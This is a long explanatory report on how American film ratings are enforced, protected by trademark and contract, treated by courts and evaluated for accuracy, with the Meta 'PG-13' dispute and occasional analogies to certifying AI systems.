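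Cinemas improved more slowly than game retailers, which started far behind them and overtook them by 2008. In the 2012 survey, the FTC found that Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game but sold R-rated DVDs to 51 percent of the teenagers who tried to buy one. Both products had the same age limit of 17, so the difference must come from how Target handled them.

Cinema chains also differed widely. In the FTC's survey (2008), National Amusements sold tickets to 13 percent of the teenagers and Kerasotes Theaters to 80 percent. A year later, Kerasotes was among the three strictest chains and turned away at least 80 percent. Public embarrassment may have helped, but its 2008 figure came from only 15 visits, and results from so few visits can vary widely by chance. National Amusements sold tickets in 45 percent of 11 visits in the FTC's 2010–11 survey. AMC, a much larger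 chain, provides better evidence of improvement. It sold to 20 percent in 2008, 11 percent in 2010–11 and 5 percent in 2012.

*NATO Applauds Reported Gains in Ratings Enforcement* (Dager, 2013) reports that the cinema owners' association welcomed the 2012 result, in which cinemas turned away 76 percent of the teenagers. That is a good result for a rule with no legal penalty, although almost one teenager in four still got a ticket. More than that probably got in, because the survey did not count teenagers who bought a ticket for a PG film and then walked into a different screen. The figures are also 14 years old.

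### What an NC-17 costs

The failure of *Showgirls* is weak evidence that an NC-17 rating is a "kiss of death", though people usually cite it as the proof. The rating did not keep the film out of cinemas. MGM/UA opened it in 1,388 of them in 1995, the widest release any NC-17 film has had. It earned about $20 million in American cinemas, less than half of its $45 million budget, but critics hated it, and plenty of expensive R-rated films lose money too.

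*The Dreamers* did better. Fox Searchlight kept the film's NC-17 rating for its American cinema release and later sold both that version and an R-rated cut on DVD. A company spokesman said it had no problem booking cinemas and was satisfied with what the film earned. He said only one newspaper, in Salt Lake City, refused its advertisement. The Spanish film *Bad Education* earned $5.2 million with an NC-17 in 2004, a moderate success for a foreign-language film.

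Neither film needed a thousand cinemas, so neither had much to lose when the chains refused to show it. An NC-17 costs a film the most when it would otherwise open widely, but producers cut such films to an R before release. The earnings of released NC-17 films therefore understate what the rating would cost a typical studio film. In 2000 the Directors Guild of America called the rating an "abject failure", arguing that cutting adult films to an R spoiled the directors' work and made children more likely to see them, since a child can see an R-rated film with a parent.

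The big studios still release NC-17 films very rarely. In August 2026 Warner Bros. announced its first in more than 20 years, Ken Russell's *The Devils*, from 1971 (Zwiezen, 2026, *WB Is Releasing Its First NC-17 Movie In Over 20 Years*). The uncut version was due in October (Anderson, 2026, *Controversial Film THE DEVILS Releasing NC-17 Cut Over 50 Years Later*). A studio risks much less on a 55-year-old film with a devoted following than on a new one that has to earn back its budget.

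### Streaming

*Blonde*, Netflix's 2022 film about Marilyn Monroe, was the first film made for a streaming service to receive an NC-17 rating. Netflix showed it briefly in cinemas to qualify for awards, but most of its audience would watch at home, so Netflix had little to lose if cinemas refused to show it. Netflix owned both the film and its main outlet, much as an AI company owns both its chatbot and the website where people use it.

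A streaming service could offer the cut and uncut versions of the thriller to the same number of homes, so there would be little reason to cut it. Netflix and Amazon both belong to the MPA, but they can release a film directly on their services without submitting it to CARA.

A streaming service can also be stricter than a cinema. When Disney+ released the recording of the musical *Hamilton* in 2020, it did not carry films rated above PG-13. The show's writer, Lin-Manuel Miranda, removed two of its three uses of the strongest expletive to stay within that limit. A cinema could have shown the full version with an R. As *Blonde* and *Hamilton* show, whether an explicit film is at a disadvantage on streaming depends on what kind of service the owner wants to run.

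Streaming also moves the age check from the box office to the home. In 2009 the FTC thought subscription services gave parents strong protection, because an account required regular payment and a password. But a child using the family's account doesn't have to provide either, so the rating restricts that child only if a parent has turned on parental controls.

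## How trademark and contract protect the rating symbols

A cinema can turn teenagers away from an R-rated film only if it can trust the rating. The MPA uses trademark law to stop outsiders from putting its symbols on films that CARA has not rated, and a contract to control what distributors do with films that CARA has rated.

### Certification marks

The MPA has registered G, PG, PG-13, R and NC-17 with the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office as certification marks, which others may use only if the marks' owner has certified their product. An ordinary trademark, such as a studio's logo, identifies who made a product. Under CARA's rules, producers may not apply the rating symbols themselves, and unauthorised use counts as trademark infringement, so the MPA can sue a producer who prints an R on the poster for a film CARA hasn't rated.

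Rating symbols, from G to NC-17, are certification marks, but they certify only that CARA gave a film that rating, not that the film met a standard. The rules say that even a G is not a "certificate of approval".

Under American trademark law, a certification mark can be cancelled if its owner does not control how others use it. The MPA therefore has a reason to object even to uses that would not fool a parent. In a 1986 case before District Judge Keenan, it asked a federal court in New York for an injunction against a dress company called Rated R Clothing, Inc. In 2015 it sent a cease-and-desist letter to the brewery 612 Brew, which had applied to register the name of its "Rated R" beer. The brewery replied that it worked in a different industry, but it gave up the name, according to TorrentFreak's *MPAA Trademark Forces “Rated R” Beer To Drop Its Name*. Its co-founder said the association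 would have objected to any name containing the word "rated".

### How the association lost the X

The association had never registered the X as a trademark, so anyone could use it. At first the letter meant a film for adults, such as *A Clockwork Orange* (1971). Then pornographers began using it to advertise films that no rater had seen. The raters had not changed their standard, but audiences could not tell whether CARA or a pornographer had assigned an X, so they came to read every X as a sign of pornography.

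By 1990 this had become a problem for serious films about sex and violence. *The Cook, the Thief, His Wife & Her Lover* opened in American cinemas without a rating, and so did *Henry: Portrait of a Serial Killer*. That August, the Los Angeles Times' *Henry Miller Meets the MPAA* (1990) reported that Philip Kaufman's *Henry & June* had apparently received the "dreaded X rating" and that its American release was uncertain. A month later the association replaced the X with NC-17, and *Henry & June* became the first film to carry it.

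Because the association registered NC-17 as a trademark, a pornographer who uses it without a rating from CARA infringes the mark. But registration could not make cinemas accept the rating, and it doesn't protect a film from what people think of the symbol.

### The false R on *I Spit on Your Grave*

The association gave *I Spit on Your Grave* (1978) an R. The producer then added rape scenes that would have earned it an X, but kept using the R rating. Around 1984, the association sued the producers and distributors for trademark infringement. According to one account, the association won. According to another, the two sides agreed that the most explicit material would be cut, and the association restored the R.

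The raters had given the R in this case to a different version of the film. To prevent this, the MPA ties each rating to one particular version by contract.

### One rating for one version

Everyone who submits a film signs an agreement that incorporates CARA's rules and the MPA's advertising rules. The agreement also covers the distributor's parent companies, subsidiaries and agents, and anyone who later acquires the rights and releases the film in the United States.

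Every copy shown or sold in the country must be identical to the one CARA rated and carry the number of its rating certificate. CARA may keep a copy of any version it receives and compare it with what cinemas are showing. A developer that keeps updating its AI model would find it hard to promise that every copy is identical to the rated one.

A distributor can still change the film, but the new version needs its own rating. If the old version has not been released yet, the distributor surrenders the old certificate and the new rating replaces the old one. If the old version has already been released, its rating stands and CARA issues another for the new version.

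Before releasing a version of a film with a different rating, a distributor must normally withdraw the original version and all advertising for it from cinemas nationwide, then wait at least 90 days. Without this gap, a parent who had heard that a film was now PG-13 might send a child to a cinema still showing the R-rated version. CARA's chair can shorten the wait for good cause, for example if the original played briefly in only a few cinemas. Two versions with the same rating can run at the same time.

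The waiting period also applies if one of the versions is unrated. Under the current rules, the PG-13 version of *Bully* would normally have had to wait, because the unrated version was already in cinemas.

The contract even covers unrated DVDs of films that were rated earlier. The packaging must give the earlier rating and the reasons for it, and explain that the unrated version contains different material. The distributor may not disparage the rating or undermine the rating system in its advertising. In the 2000s, one distributor used the slogan "too hardcore for theaters" for an unrated disc, which might break that rule today.

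### Approval of advertising

The Advertising Administration, a separate division of the MPA funded by the fees CARA collects, checks how distributors promote rated films. The MPA's *Advertising Administration Rules* (2025) require distributors to submit all advertising before using it, including trailers, posters, press kits and social media campaigns. The division judges whether most American parents would find each advertisement suitable for the people who will see it.

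Billboards and posters must be suitable for everyone, since children will see them. Other advertising can contain stronger material if the distributor shows it only in approved places. A trailer for an R-rated film can't play before a G or PG film, and a trailer for an NC-17 film can't play before a G, PG or PG-13 film. The strongest trailers may play only before films rated R or NC-17.

The rules also cover how the rating appears. A television advertisement must show the rating for at least four seconds, and one that runs for more than ten seconds must also include it in the soundtrack. In the 14 days before a film opens, all new advertising must carry the rating.

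A distributor that appeals a rating may not advertise the film between the rating's certification and the appeal hearing unless the division grants an exception. CARA normally schedules the hearing at least ten business days after the distributor files, so the film can lose two weeks or more of publicity. This gives distributors another reason to cut a film instead of appealing.

The distributor is responsible for unapproved advertising even if someone else posted it or the distributor used it by accident.

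Trailers also have a volume limit. An independent audio firm takes one copy of every trailer from circulation and measures the sound again, and the division may withdraw its approval if the trailer is too loud. CARA's rules allow it to compare the films in cinemas with the versions it rated, but do not require it to check every film.

### Sanctions

If a distributor breaks the rating rules, CARA's chair can bring a case against it. The heads of the MPA and Cinema United hold a hearing within ten business days and decide the case together. They can:

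- revoke the film's rating
- suspend the rating process for a film that has no rating yet, or remove the film from it
- suspend the rating of the distributor's other films for as long as they think appropriate
- suspend the distributor from the rating system for up to 90 days
- impose any other sanction they consider appropriate.

Their decision is final, but they can drop the case if the distributor corrects the problem first. The chairman of the MPA alone decides on breaches of the advertising rules. The chairman can also require the distributor to get approval for every place where it plans to advertise the film. After a first sanction, the chairman can punish another breach without a formal hearing.

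When a film loses its rating, the distributor must immediately withdraw all rated copies from cinemas and ask home-video distributors in writing to return theirs. Only a company outside the MPA could then try to show the film unrated.

The list of sanctions includes no fines, unlike the Production Code. The sanctions are a threat because some cinemas refuse unrated films. A 90-day suspension could seriously harm a distributor with a release date approaching, but would matter much less to one whose films go straight to streaming.

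The contract also limits a distributor's ability to challenge CARA in court. Any rating dispute the parties cannot settle themselves must go to mediation and then to binding arbitration in Los Angeles. A distributor that sues instead must pay the other side's legal costs, even if it wins.

### Meta and the PG-13 rating

On 14 October 2025 Meta announced that new content settings for Instagram's Teen Accounts would be "guided by the PG-13 rating". The settings limited what users under 18 could see (Rozen, 2026, *Meta to limit PG-13 rating use for teen accounts*, Reuters). Teenagers needed a parent's permission to opt out. According to TheWrap's *Meta and MPA Reach Compromise to Limit PG-13 Rating References*, they could no longer follow accounts unsuitable for their age, search for terms such as "suicide" or open questionable links in private messages. The settings were also meant to stop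 AI from giving them inappropriate responses.

Rivkin, the MPA's chairman, objected the same day in the *MPA Statement on Instagram Using the PG-13 Rating* (2025). He said that Meta had not contacted the association before its announcement and that any claim of a connection with film ratings was inaccurate. Meta had not submitted a film to CARA for these settings, so the MPA had no rating contract to enforce and had to rely on its trademark.

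The MPA sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter on 28 October, and Rivkin set out the association's objections in the Washington Post on 6 November. On 19 December Meta changed "guided by PG-13" to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+" in its original announcement and added a disclaimer.

Meta and the Motion Picture Association (MPA) announced an agreement on 31 March 2026, which took effect on 15 April. Meta agreed to refer to PG-13 much less often and to use a disclaimer similar to the one it had added in December. *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (MPA, 2026) gives the disclaimer's full text. In it, Meta says that social media and films differ in many ways, that it did not work with the MPA on the settings, and that the MPA does not endorse or approve them and is "not rating any content on Instagram". Meta says it took inspiration from the MPA's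 public guidelines because parents already know them, but that its moderation systems are not the same as a ratings board. Meta may use a shorter disclaimer where space is limited.

A Meta spokesperson said the company had compared its policies with the film criteria for ages 13 and over and was not changing the policies. The agreement therefore changed how Meta described the settings but not the settings themselves. No court ruled on whether the original wording infringed the trademark, and the dispute did not test how well the settings worked.

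The MPA had a good reason to object to Meta's use of PG-13, even if Meta's filters worked well. Anyone can read CARA's criteria and write a similar policy. But to parents, a PG-13 rating also means that a panel of other parents watched the whole film and voted on it. Instagram's users post far too much for a panel to review, so Meta has to rely heavily on automated filtering. People trust the label because of human review, but Meta was using it for posts that, in most cases, no person had reviewed.

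As a hypothetical example, suppose that one in every 1,000 posts that get through a filter is unsuitable for a 13-year-old, and that a teenager looks at 300 posts a day. The teenager would see about two unsuitable posts a week. Although 99.9 percent of the posts that got through would be suitable, a parent who took "PG-13" to mean that someone had checked everything would be wrong.

The label fits AI responses even less well. A chatbot writes its answer after the teenager asks a question, so nobody could have reviewed that answer when Meta announced the settings. To judge a filter or a chatbot, parents would need to know how often unsuitable material gets through in tests. The MPA's announcement of the agreement did not include that figure.

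## What governments may do with a private rating

Meta used the name PG-13 for a product that CARA had never rated. Some American states and cities went further and wrote private ratings into law, so a cinema could face prosecution for admitting a teenager to an R-rated film. Federal judges blocked such laws in Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Minnesota. A legislature may keep some material from minors, but these judges expected it to set the legal standard itself.

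### Two rulings on one day

On 22 April 1968 the Supreme Court upheld one law that kept material from minors and struck down another.

The first case concerned Sam Ginsberg, who ran a stationery shop and luncheonette in New York State and had twice sold "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old boy. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the magazines were not obscene for adults, but New York made it a crime to sell sexual pictures "harmful to minors" to anyone under 17. To meet that definition, according to the Federalist Society, the material had to appeal mainly to minors' "prurient, shameful or morbid interest", offend adult standards of what is suitable for minors, and have no redeeming social importance for them. The justices upheld Ginsberg's conviction. New York did not have to prove that the magazines harmed children, only that legislators could rationally think so.

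The second case came from Dallas, where a board of nine unpaid members classified films as "suitable" or "not suitable" for under-16s. A cinema that knowingly let an unaccompanied child into a "not suitable" film could be fined up to $200. If a cinema rejected the board's classification, the board had three days to go to court, and the classification lapsed unless a judge issued an injunction within ten days of the rejection. These deadlines removed most of the delays that had led the Supreme Court to strike down Maryland's film licensing in 1965.

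The problem was the standard for judging a film unsuitable. A film was unsuitable if, for example, it portrayed "sexual promiscuity" in a way likely to encourage it, and the board could find that likely if the film made such conduct look "acceptable" or "commonly accepted". When the board applied this standard to *Viva Maria*, a French comedy, eight members voted against the film, though only five had watched it. The board gave no reasons, and the trial judge said only that "two or three features" looked unsuitable to him.

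In *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. City of Dallas* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Dallas's film classification ordinance as too vague, by eight votes to one, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. Dallas*. Justice Thurgood Marshall worried that a film-maker unsure what the words meant might choose "nothing but the innocuous", especially since other cities were copying Dallas. He contrasted the ordinance with New York's narrow definition. A city could still classify films for children if it defined its criteria precisely.

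CARA's own standards would probably be too vague to pass that test. Vagueness is acceptable in a private rating, because CARA cannot fine anyone, but it becomes a constitutional problem when a legislature attaches a penalty to the rating.

### Writing ratings into law

Pennsylvania tried to stop cinemas from showing unsuitable trailers to families. The state made it a crime to advertise a film as suitable for children based on its rating and then show anything in the same programme that was unsuitable "under the standards" of the film association's raters. A first offence carried a fine of up to $1,000, and a later one could bring two years in prison.

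The association sued the Philadelphia district attorney, Arlen Specter, and won. In *Motion Picture Association of America, Inc. v. Specter* (1970), Judge Kraft found that the raters had no defined standards. Twelve people watched films and graded them by their own reactions. The ratings also didn't match the statute, which divided films into suitable and unsuitable for children, while an R rating let children in with a parent. The law applied only to cinemas that showed rated films, so a cinema could avoid prosecution by dropping the ratings.

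Kenosha, Wisconsin, barred under-18s from films rated R or X unless a parent, guardian or spouse came with them. In July 1970 a couple took their children and three of the children's friends to see *Woodstock*, which was rated R. A cinema employee turned the young people away because they had no birth certificates proving who their parents were. The couple sued, and the city admitted that it did not know what standards the raters used, if any. The ordinance contained a legal definition of "harmful to minors", but a local appeals board applied it only if a citizen asked for a film to be reclassified. In *Engdahl v. City of Kenosha, Wisconsin* (1970), Judge Reynolds held that this wrongly put the burden on citizens, because a censor must prove that a film is unprotected. He suspended the ordinance until a full trial.

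In 2006, Minnesota also tried to enforce private ratings by law, this time for video games. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which the games industry set up, gives games ratings such as M for mature and AO for adults only. The state set a penalty of up to $25 for anyone under 17 who knowingly bought or rented a game with either rating. It defended the law by arguing that the Kenosha ordinance had failed only because film raters lacked clear standards, whereas the ESRB had trained reviewers and established procedures.

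In *Entertainment Software Ass'n v. Hatch* (2006), Chief Judge Rosenbaum rejected that argument on two grounds. The state had not shown what the reviewers' standards were or whether different panels applied them consistently. More fundamentally, the ESRB was a private body "with no duty to answer to the public". A publisher could challenge a rating, but the public and the state could not, however harsh or lenient it was.

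A rater can fix vagueness by publishing precise criteria, as CARA has partly done since 1970, but better criteria are not enough if the objection is to delegating power to a rater that nobody elected or supervises. The higher courts have not settled that point in a ratings case. When Minnesota appealed, Judge Wollman's opinion in *Entertainment Software Ass'n v. Swanson* (2008) upheld the injunction because the state had not proved that violent games harm children, though he wrote that the level of proof precedent demanded "may reflect a refined estrangement from reality". The opinion expressly left the delegation question open.

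The film association and the cinema owners supported the games industry in that appeal. Bamberger and Balaban (2006), in *Brief of American Booksellers Foundation for Free Expression*, argued on their behalf that turning ratings into law would discourage companies from using them and leave parents with less information. The industry had an obvious interest in this argument, but the Pennsylvania law would have had that effect.

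Tennessee's law shows a more practical difficulty, which is that a law may not match the private ratings it relies on. From 1989 it required multiplexes to stop minors from buying a ticket for a G or PG film and then walking into one rated R or X. The Tennessee Code's *Restrictions on showings* (2010) still had that wording. The law set the age limit at 18, although the raters' limit was 17. It did not mention PG-13, so, read literally, it did not cover a teenager who walked into an R-rated film with a PG-13 ticket. It did not mention NC-17 either, because the association replaced the X with that rating a year after the law passed.

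In 2013 legislators replaced the provision. Under the Tennessee Code's *Restrictions on showings* (2019), a cinema may not admit minors to a film found "harmful to minors" under the state's own definition. Advertising a film with a rating other than the one it received is also a deceptive practice. The second rule still relies on a private rating, but it punishes only false statements about that rating and does not let the rater determine what anyone may watch.

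### When a voluntary rating defeats a law

California avoided the delegation problem by writing its own definition of a violent game and banning sales of such games to under-18s, but the Supreme Court struck the law down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The Entertainment Software Association's *First Amendment* quotes the Court's statement that games, like books and films, communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music. The majority read the Ginsberg ruling as covering only sexual material, and found no American tradition of shielding children from violent stories. California therefore had to show that the law served a compelling need and that no less restrictive measure would meet it.

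The games industry's ratings helped to defeat the law. At the federal appeals court, Judge Consuelo Callahan named "the improved ESRB rating system" among the less restrictive alternatives, according to the Entertainment Software Association (2024). The Supreme Court majority agreed that the voluntary system already achieved much of what the law was meant to do, citing results from the FTC's undercover shoppers. A voluntary rating system that shops enforce is therefore a legal defence against a compulsory one, at least for products that count as speech.

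### Suing the rater

The First Amendment restrains only governments, so a film-maker cannot use it against CARA. Miramax instead argued that the rating was arbitrary when it asked a New York court in 1990 to overturn the X given to Pedro Almodóvar's *Tie Me Up! Tie Me Down!* Justice Charles Ramos dismissed the case in July because Miramax had not shown that the raters treated its film unfairly, but he criticised them for treating sex more harshly than violence and for not consulting experts on children. The association dropped the X two months after winning the case, so the publicity from the lawsuit may have achieved more than the legal argument did.

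Timothy Forsyth, a parent, brought the opposite complaint in *Forsyth v. Motion Picture Association of America* (2016). He argued that rating films with smoking G, PG or PG-13 misled parents about a danger to their children, and he wanted such films rated R. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit and treated the ratings as protected opinion. With a PG-13, the raters give their view of what most parents would think rather than a guarantee that the film is harmless, so the rating is hard to prove false.

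### Competitors judging competitors

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Film ratings come close to breaking this law because the large studios help run the system. An independent distributor whose film got an NC-17 could claim that its rivals had shut it out of the market.

Competitors run much less antitrust risk when they publish a joint opinion about a product than when they agree not to deal with anyone who lacks their approval. The Production Code went from the first to the second because the studios that granted the seal also owned the first-run cinemas. *Not Yet Rated* (Piepenburg, 2018) notes that the association's lawyers later advised it to drop the $25,000 fines because they feared antitrust liability. Under the ratings system, each cinema company decides for itself whether to show unrated films, and people with a stake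 in a film may not hear its appeal. Both features make an antitrust claim harder to win. In 1970, a federal judge in New York refused to block the X rating of *Tropic of Cancer* in a case that raised antitrust claims.

Lawsuits over the certification of ordinary products have been more dangerous for certifiers. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas burners alleged that a trade association had denied it a seal of approval after tests influenced by its competitors, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for its burners. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed. An AI company could make a similar claim if its rivals controlled a certifier and cloud providers jointly agreed to refuse uncertified models.

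### Pressure from Washington

Officials have often got the film industry to do things they could not lawfully order. Piepenburg writes that just before the studios adopted the Production Code in 1930, President Hoover was considering antitrust action and members of Congress had introduced censorship bills. Fear of local laws after the Dallas ruling helped Valenti win support for the ratings in 1968.

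The pressure returned after the shooting at Columbine High School in April 1999. In June, President Clinton asked the FTC and the Justice Department to investigate whether entertainment companies were marketing violent products to children. The same month, cinema owners promised at the White House to check teenagers' identification for R-rated films. The House of Representatives voted 282 to 146 against a proposal to make it a crime to sell very violent material to minors. In 2000, six medical and public health organisations told a congressional summit that well over 1,000 studies pointed to a link between media violence and aggression in some children. Minnesota later used their statement in the case Wollman decided.

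In September 2000, the FTC reported that studios had aimed the marketing of 35 out of 44 films rated R for violence at children under 17, even though the studios' own association warned parents about these films. The FTC asked the industry to stop and to enforce its own rules, but did not ask Congress to regulate content, partly because of the First Amendment. Studio heads appeared before a Senate committee that month, and the association produced a 12-point plan on marketing. The FTC kept checking with undercover shoppers and had issued six follow-up reports by 2009.

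Critics can reasonably say that a system built and repaired under such threats is only partly private. That is true of the age checks and marketing rules, which officials demanded and then monitored. It is much less true of individual ratings, since no official voted on *Bully* or *Blue Valentine*, and the FTC did not tell CARA which films deserved an R.

Courts also limit how far officials can go with informal pressure. Cinemas had no legal duty to cut or drop a film when Milwaukee's film commission recommended it, but Shepherd Express says the commission had the final word for most of its 58 years. The commission could also start proceedings to have a film declared obscene. Most of the city's cinemas sued in *National Ass'n of Theatre Owners of Wisconsin, Inc. v. Motion Picture Commission* (1971), and the commission dissolved itself after the judge ruled against it. Senators may threaten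 a bill on film marketing, but an official who threatens a cinema over a particular film is likely to violate the First Amendment. The Supreme Court unanimously reaffirmed the rule against such coercion in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024).

### Laws that rely on AI certificates

California's games law failed because games are speech, and the state could not show that the law met a compelling need by the least restrictive means. Because games are speech, there is also a strong presumption against requiring approval before their release. Whether a chatbot's answers are speech remains unsettled. In a 2025 case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech. A law that kept teenagers away from chatbots because of the stories they tell would invite a challenge like the one to California's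 law. A law requiring developers to protect frontier models from theft would have much less to do with expression. If courts treated such a law as ordinary product regulation, a state could require a licence even where voluntary certification worked well.

The delegation problem depends less on whether the product is speech. In the Minnesota case the game companies raised it under the constitutional guarantee of due process, which covers every product, although Judge Rosenbaum also relied on the First Amendment. The usual remedy is for the government to supervise the private body. The federal workplace safety agency requires private laboratories to test certain electrical equipment, but it decides which laboratories qualify and can withdraw its recognition. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme run by a private company because the Federal Communications Commission keeps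 the final say. State constitutions also limit delegation, and the limits vary by state. A state that punished the sale of uncertified AI systems would be in a stronger position than Minnesota if an agency approved the certifiers and the public could challenge their decisions. The state would also need to decide what happens when a certifier changes its standard, which Tennessee did not do for film ratings.

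Legislators can instead reward certification. The Entertainment Software Association had fought in court against Minnesota's use of its ratings, which exposed its customers to fines. It later urged the state to adopt a "safe harbor" recognising industries that already protect children online, and offered the same ratings as an example. Such a provision might shield the association's members from fines. A safe harbour is easier to defend because it punishes nobody for lacking a certificate. But if it blocks lawsuits, an injured person may lose a claim because of a private certifier's decision, and the lack of public control matters again.

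An AI certifier would face the same antitrust law as the gas association. It could rely less on the defence that protected CARA from Forsyth, because "this system passed our security test" is a statement of fact that may be false, while "most parents would accept this for a 13-year-old" is an opinion. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman who slipped in new shoes sued the publisher of Good Housekeeping because the shoes carried the magazine's seal of approval. A California appeals court allowed her to claim that the publisher had endorsed the shoes carelessly, even though it had neither made nor sold them.

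## How accurate and consistent film ratings are

Film ratings are hard to prove false in court, but researchers can still test whether parents agree with them, whether similar films get similar ratings, and whether a PG-13 allows more today than it did in 1985. A rating system could do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### What parents think

For CARA's latest survey, the polling firm PSB Insights questioned 1,502 parents online in November 2025. According to the Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026), 91 percent agreed that the ratings are helpful and 83 percent agreed that they are accurate. Fewer than half of the parents who agreed that the ratings are accurate agreed strongly.

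Only 220 of the parents, or 15 percent, had seen a film in the past year that they thought had the wrong rating. Those 220 thought about one in five of the films they saw was rated wrongly. If they saw as many films as the other parents, parents overall disagreed with roughly 3 percent of the ratings they came across. Of the 220, 72 percent said the rating was too soft and 12 percent too harsh. They complained most often about violence, then about sexual content and language.

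The organisation that issues the ratings paid for this survey, though it published the questions. PSB included only parents who had watched a film in the past six months and whose child had too, so families who avoid films were left out. The survey also probably misses many ratings that are too harsh, because a parent who keeps a child away from an R-rated film may never find out that it would have been fine.

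In the 2006 documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated*, *South Park* co-creator Matt Stone said that earlier polls of this kind proved only that parents find the ratings more useful than nothing. His objection is fair for the 91 percent, since even a crude rating helps a parent who knows nothing else about a film, but it is weaker against the 83 percent who called the ratings accurate.

The questions about particular content test CARA's rules more directly. Only 43 percent of parents would accept the harshest sexual expletive in a film rated PG-13 or lower. When PSB asked separately how appropriate the word was for a PG-13 film, about 70 percent called it inappropriate. CARA normally allows one use at PG-13, so its rule looks more lenient than most parents would like. However, the survey doesn't show what parents think of a single use, because PSB didn't specify in either question how many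 times the word occurred. PSB did test parents' reactions to one, two, three, five and ten or more uses of milder words, but left the harshest one out.

PSB tested the milder words by having each parent rate 16 invented films from short descriptions. The scale ran from 1 to 100, with PG-13 covering 37 to 63. A film with no nudity, violence or swearing scored 33 on average, near the top of PG. Adding a painting of a nude raised the score to 39, and a brief shot of a woman's bare breasts raised it to 52. CARA's rules allow brief nudity in a PG film if it isn't sexual, so parents were stricter here too.

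Parents' answers about guns were harder to reconcile. About 63 percent called gun violence inappropriate for a PG-13 film, but in the rating exercise, the average parent gave a PG-13 to a film with one scene of gun violence, even if the scene showed some blood. Parents may have pictured much more shooting when they answered the general question. Poll results about what "most American parents" think evidently depend a good deal on how parents are asked.

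### Sex and violence

Critics have complained since the system began that CARA is stricter about sex than about violence. Stephen Farber, a CARA intern for six months in 1969 and 1970, argued this in his book *The Movie Ratings Game*. According to the 2006 documentary, the association's website listed four times as many NC-17 ratings for sex as for violence.

Dan Glickman, who then led the association, replied that raters initially give more NC-17s for violence than for sex, but that studios edit the violent films down to an R. His claim and the documentary's could both be true, because the documentary counted only final ratings. Checking Glickman's claim would require CARA's records of the first votes.

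Nalkur, Jamieson and Romer (2010), in *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System*, scored 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006 for how explicit their sex and violence were. The ratings separated explicit films from milder ones better for sex than for violence. Only R-rated films had more explicit sex than films made before the ratings began, while explicit violence had spread into PG-13 films.

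The association responds that parents worry more about sex than violence. In the 2025 survey, 71 percent were very or extremely concerned about graphic sex scenes in films their children would see, 52 percent about brief nudity, and 49 percent about graphic violence. Sexual content and nudity were also parents' top concern in 2015, according to the Geena Davis Institute's *Movie Ratings* (2015).

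An older Gallup poll, reported in Carlson's *Poll Measures Potentially Offensive Movie Content*, found almost the opposite. Racial stereotypes and graphic violence offended Americans most, and nudity and sexual content offended them least. But Gallup asked the public what offended them, while PSB asked parents what concerned them in films their children would see, and an adult who isn't offended by a sex scene can still object to a child watching it.

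CARA's standard is to predict parents' opinions, and by that standard it has good grounds for treating sex more strictly than violence. Nalkur and her co-authors object to the standard and want raters to consider research linking violent media to youth violence, which would mean judging harm instead.

A standard based on majority opinion also gives little protection against majority prejudice. The 2006 documentary argued that the raters treated gay sex scenes more harshly than straight ones. The director Darren Stein said CARA gave his teen comedy *G.B.F.* an R rating "for being gay", since it had several same-sex kisses but no sex scenes, nudity, violence or strong language. If most parents did object to those kisses, the rules would require the raters to reflect that objection in the rating.

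### Similar films with different ratings

*The King's Speech* (2010), about George VI's stammer, got an R because the king swears repeatedly in one speech therapy scene. The association refused to change the rating on appeal. The British Board of Film Classification first gave the film a 15, which bars anyone under 15, then lowered it to a 12A because the king was not swearing at anyone. A 13-year-old could therefore see the film alone in London but needed a parent or guardian with them in New York.

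The two boards serve different publics, so the difference does not prove that either was wrong. The R is harder to reconcile with American ratings of other films. The American board gave a PG-13 to *Gunner Palace*, a documentary about soldiers in Iraq with 42 uses of the same word, two of them sexual, and to *The Hip Hop Project*, which had 17. Parents may well be more forgiving of how real soldiers talk, but many would presumably forgive a speech exercise too. The critic Nell Minow, quoted in Decent Films' *Ratings Creep?*, called the rule on this word "inconsistently applied".

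CARA has admitted at least one mistake. It gave Pixar's *Cars 2* (2011) a G, although the film has gunfire and a torture scene. Joan Graves, who was in charge of the ratings, later said that parents felt misled and "it was our fault". The raters had been divided, she said, but "the G's won". She had misgivings about all the talk of killing, but set them aside because the film was animated.

When raters are divided, the rating depends partly on who is on the panel. Suppose most of the people CARA might recruit would give a film a PG and the rest would give it a G. CARA picks five of them at random, they vote independently, and the majority wins. The table shows how often the panel would choose G, and how often two separate panels would disagree.

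| Possible raters who favour PG | Chance that a panel chooses G | Chance that two panels disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 2% |
| 80% | 6% | 11% |
| 70% | 16% | 27% |
| 60% | 32% | 43% |

Larger panels would help only a little. With nine raters, the 32 percent in the bottom row would fall to 27 percent. Real panels should agree more often than these, because raters have the same training and discuss the film before the final ballot. Even so, some borderline films will get a different rating than another panel would have given them.

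### Ratings creep

Ratings creep is a gradual rise in how much violence, sex or bad language the same rating allows. Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of the Harvard School of Public Health looked for it in films released between 1992 and 2003. They compared the association's ratings with descriptions of the films' content from two independent services, Screen It! and Kids-in-Mind.

The Harvard Gazette's *Study finds ‘ratings creep’* (2004) reports that violence increased in PG and PG-13 films, sexual content in PG, PG-13 and R films, and profanity in PG-13 and R films. The comparison works only if the two review services kept their standards steady. If their reviewers had become more sensitive over those years, the result would look the same as ratings creep.

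Thompson and Yokota also found large gaps in the rating descriptors. Alcohol, tobacco or drugs appeared in 93 percent of the films, including 26 of the 51 rated G, but the descriptors mentioned alcohol or drugs for only 18 percent of films. They never mentioned smoking, which appeared in 79 percent of films. The association announced in 2007 that raters would start to consider smoking when rating films.

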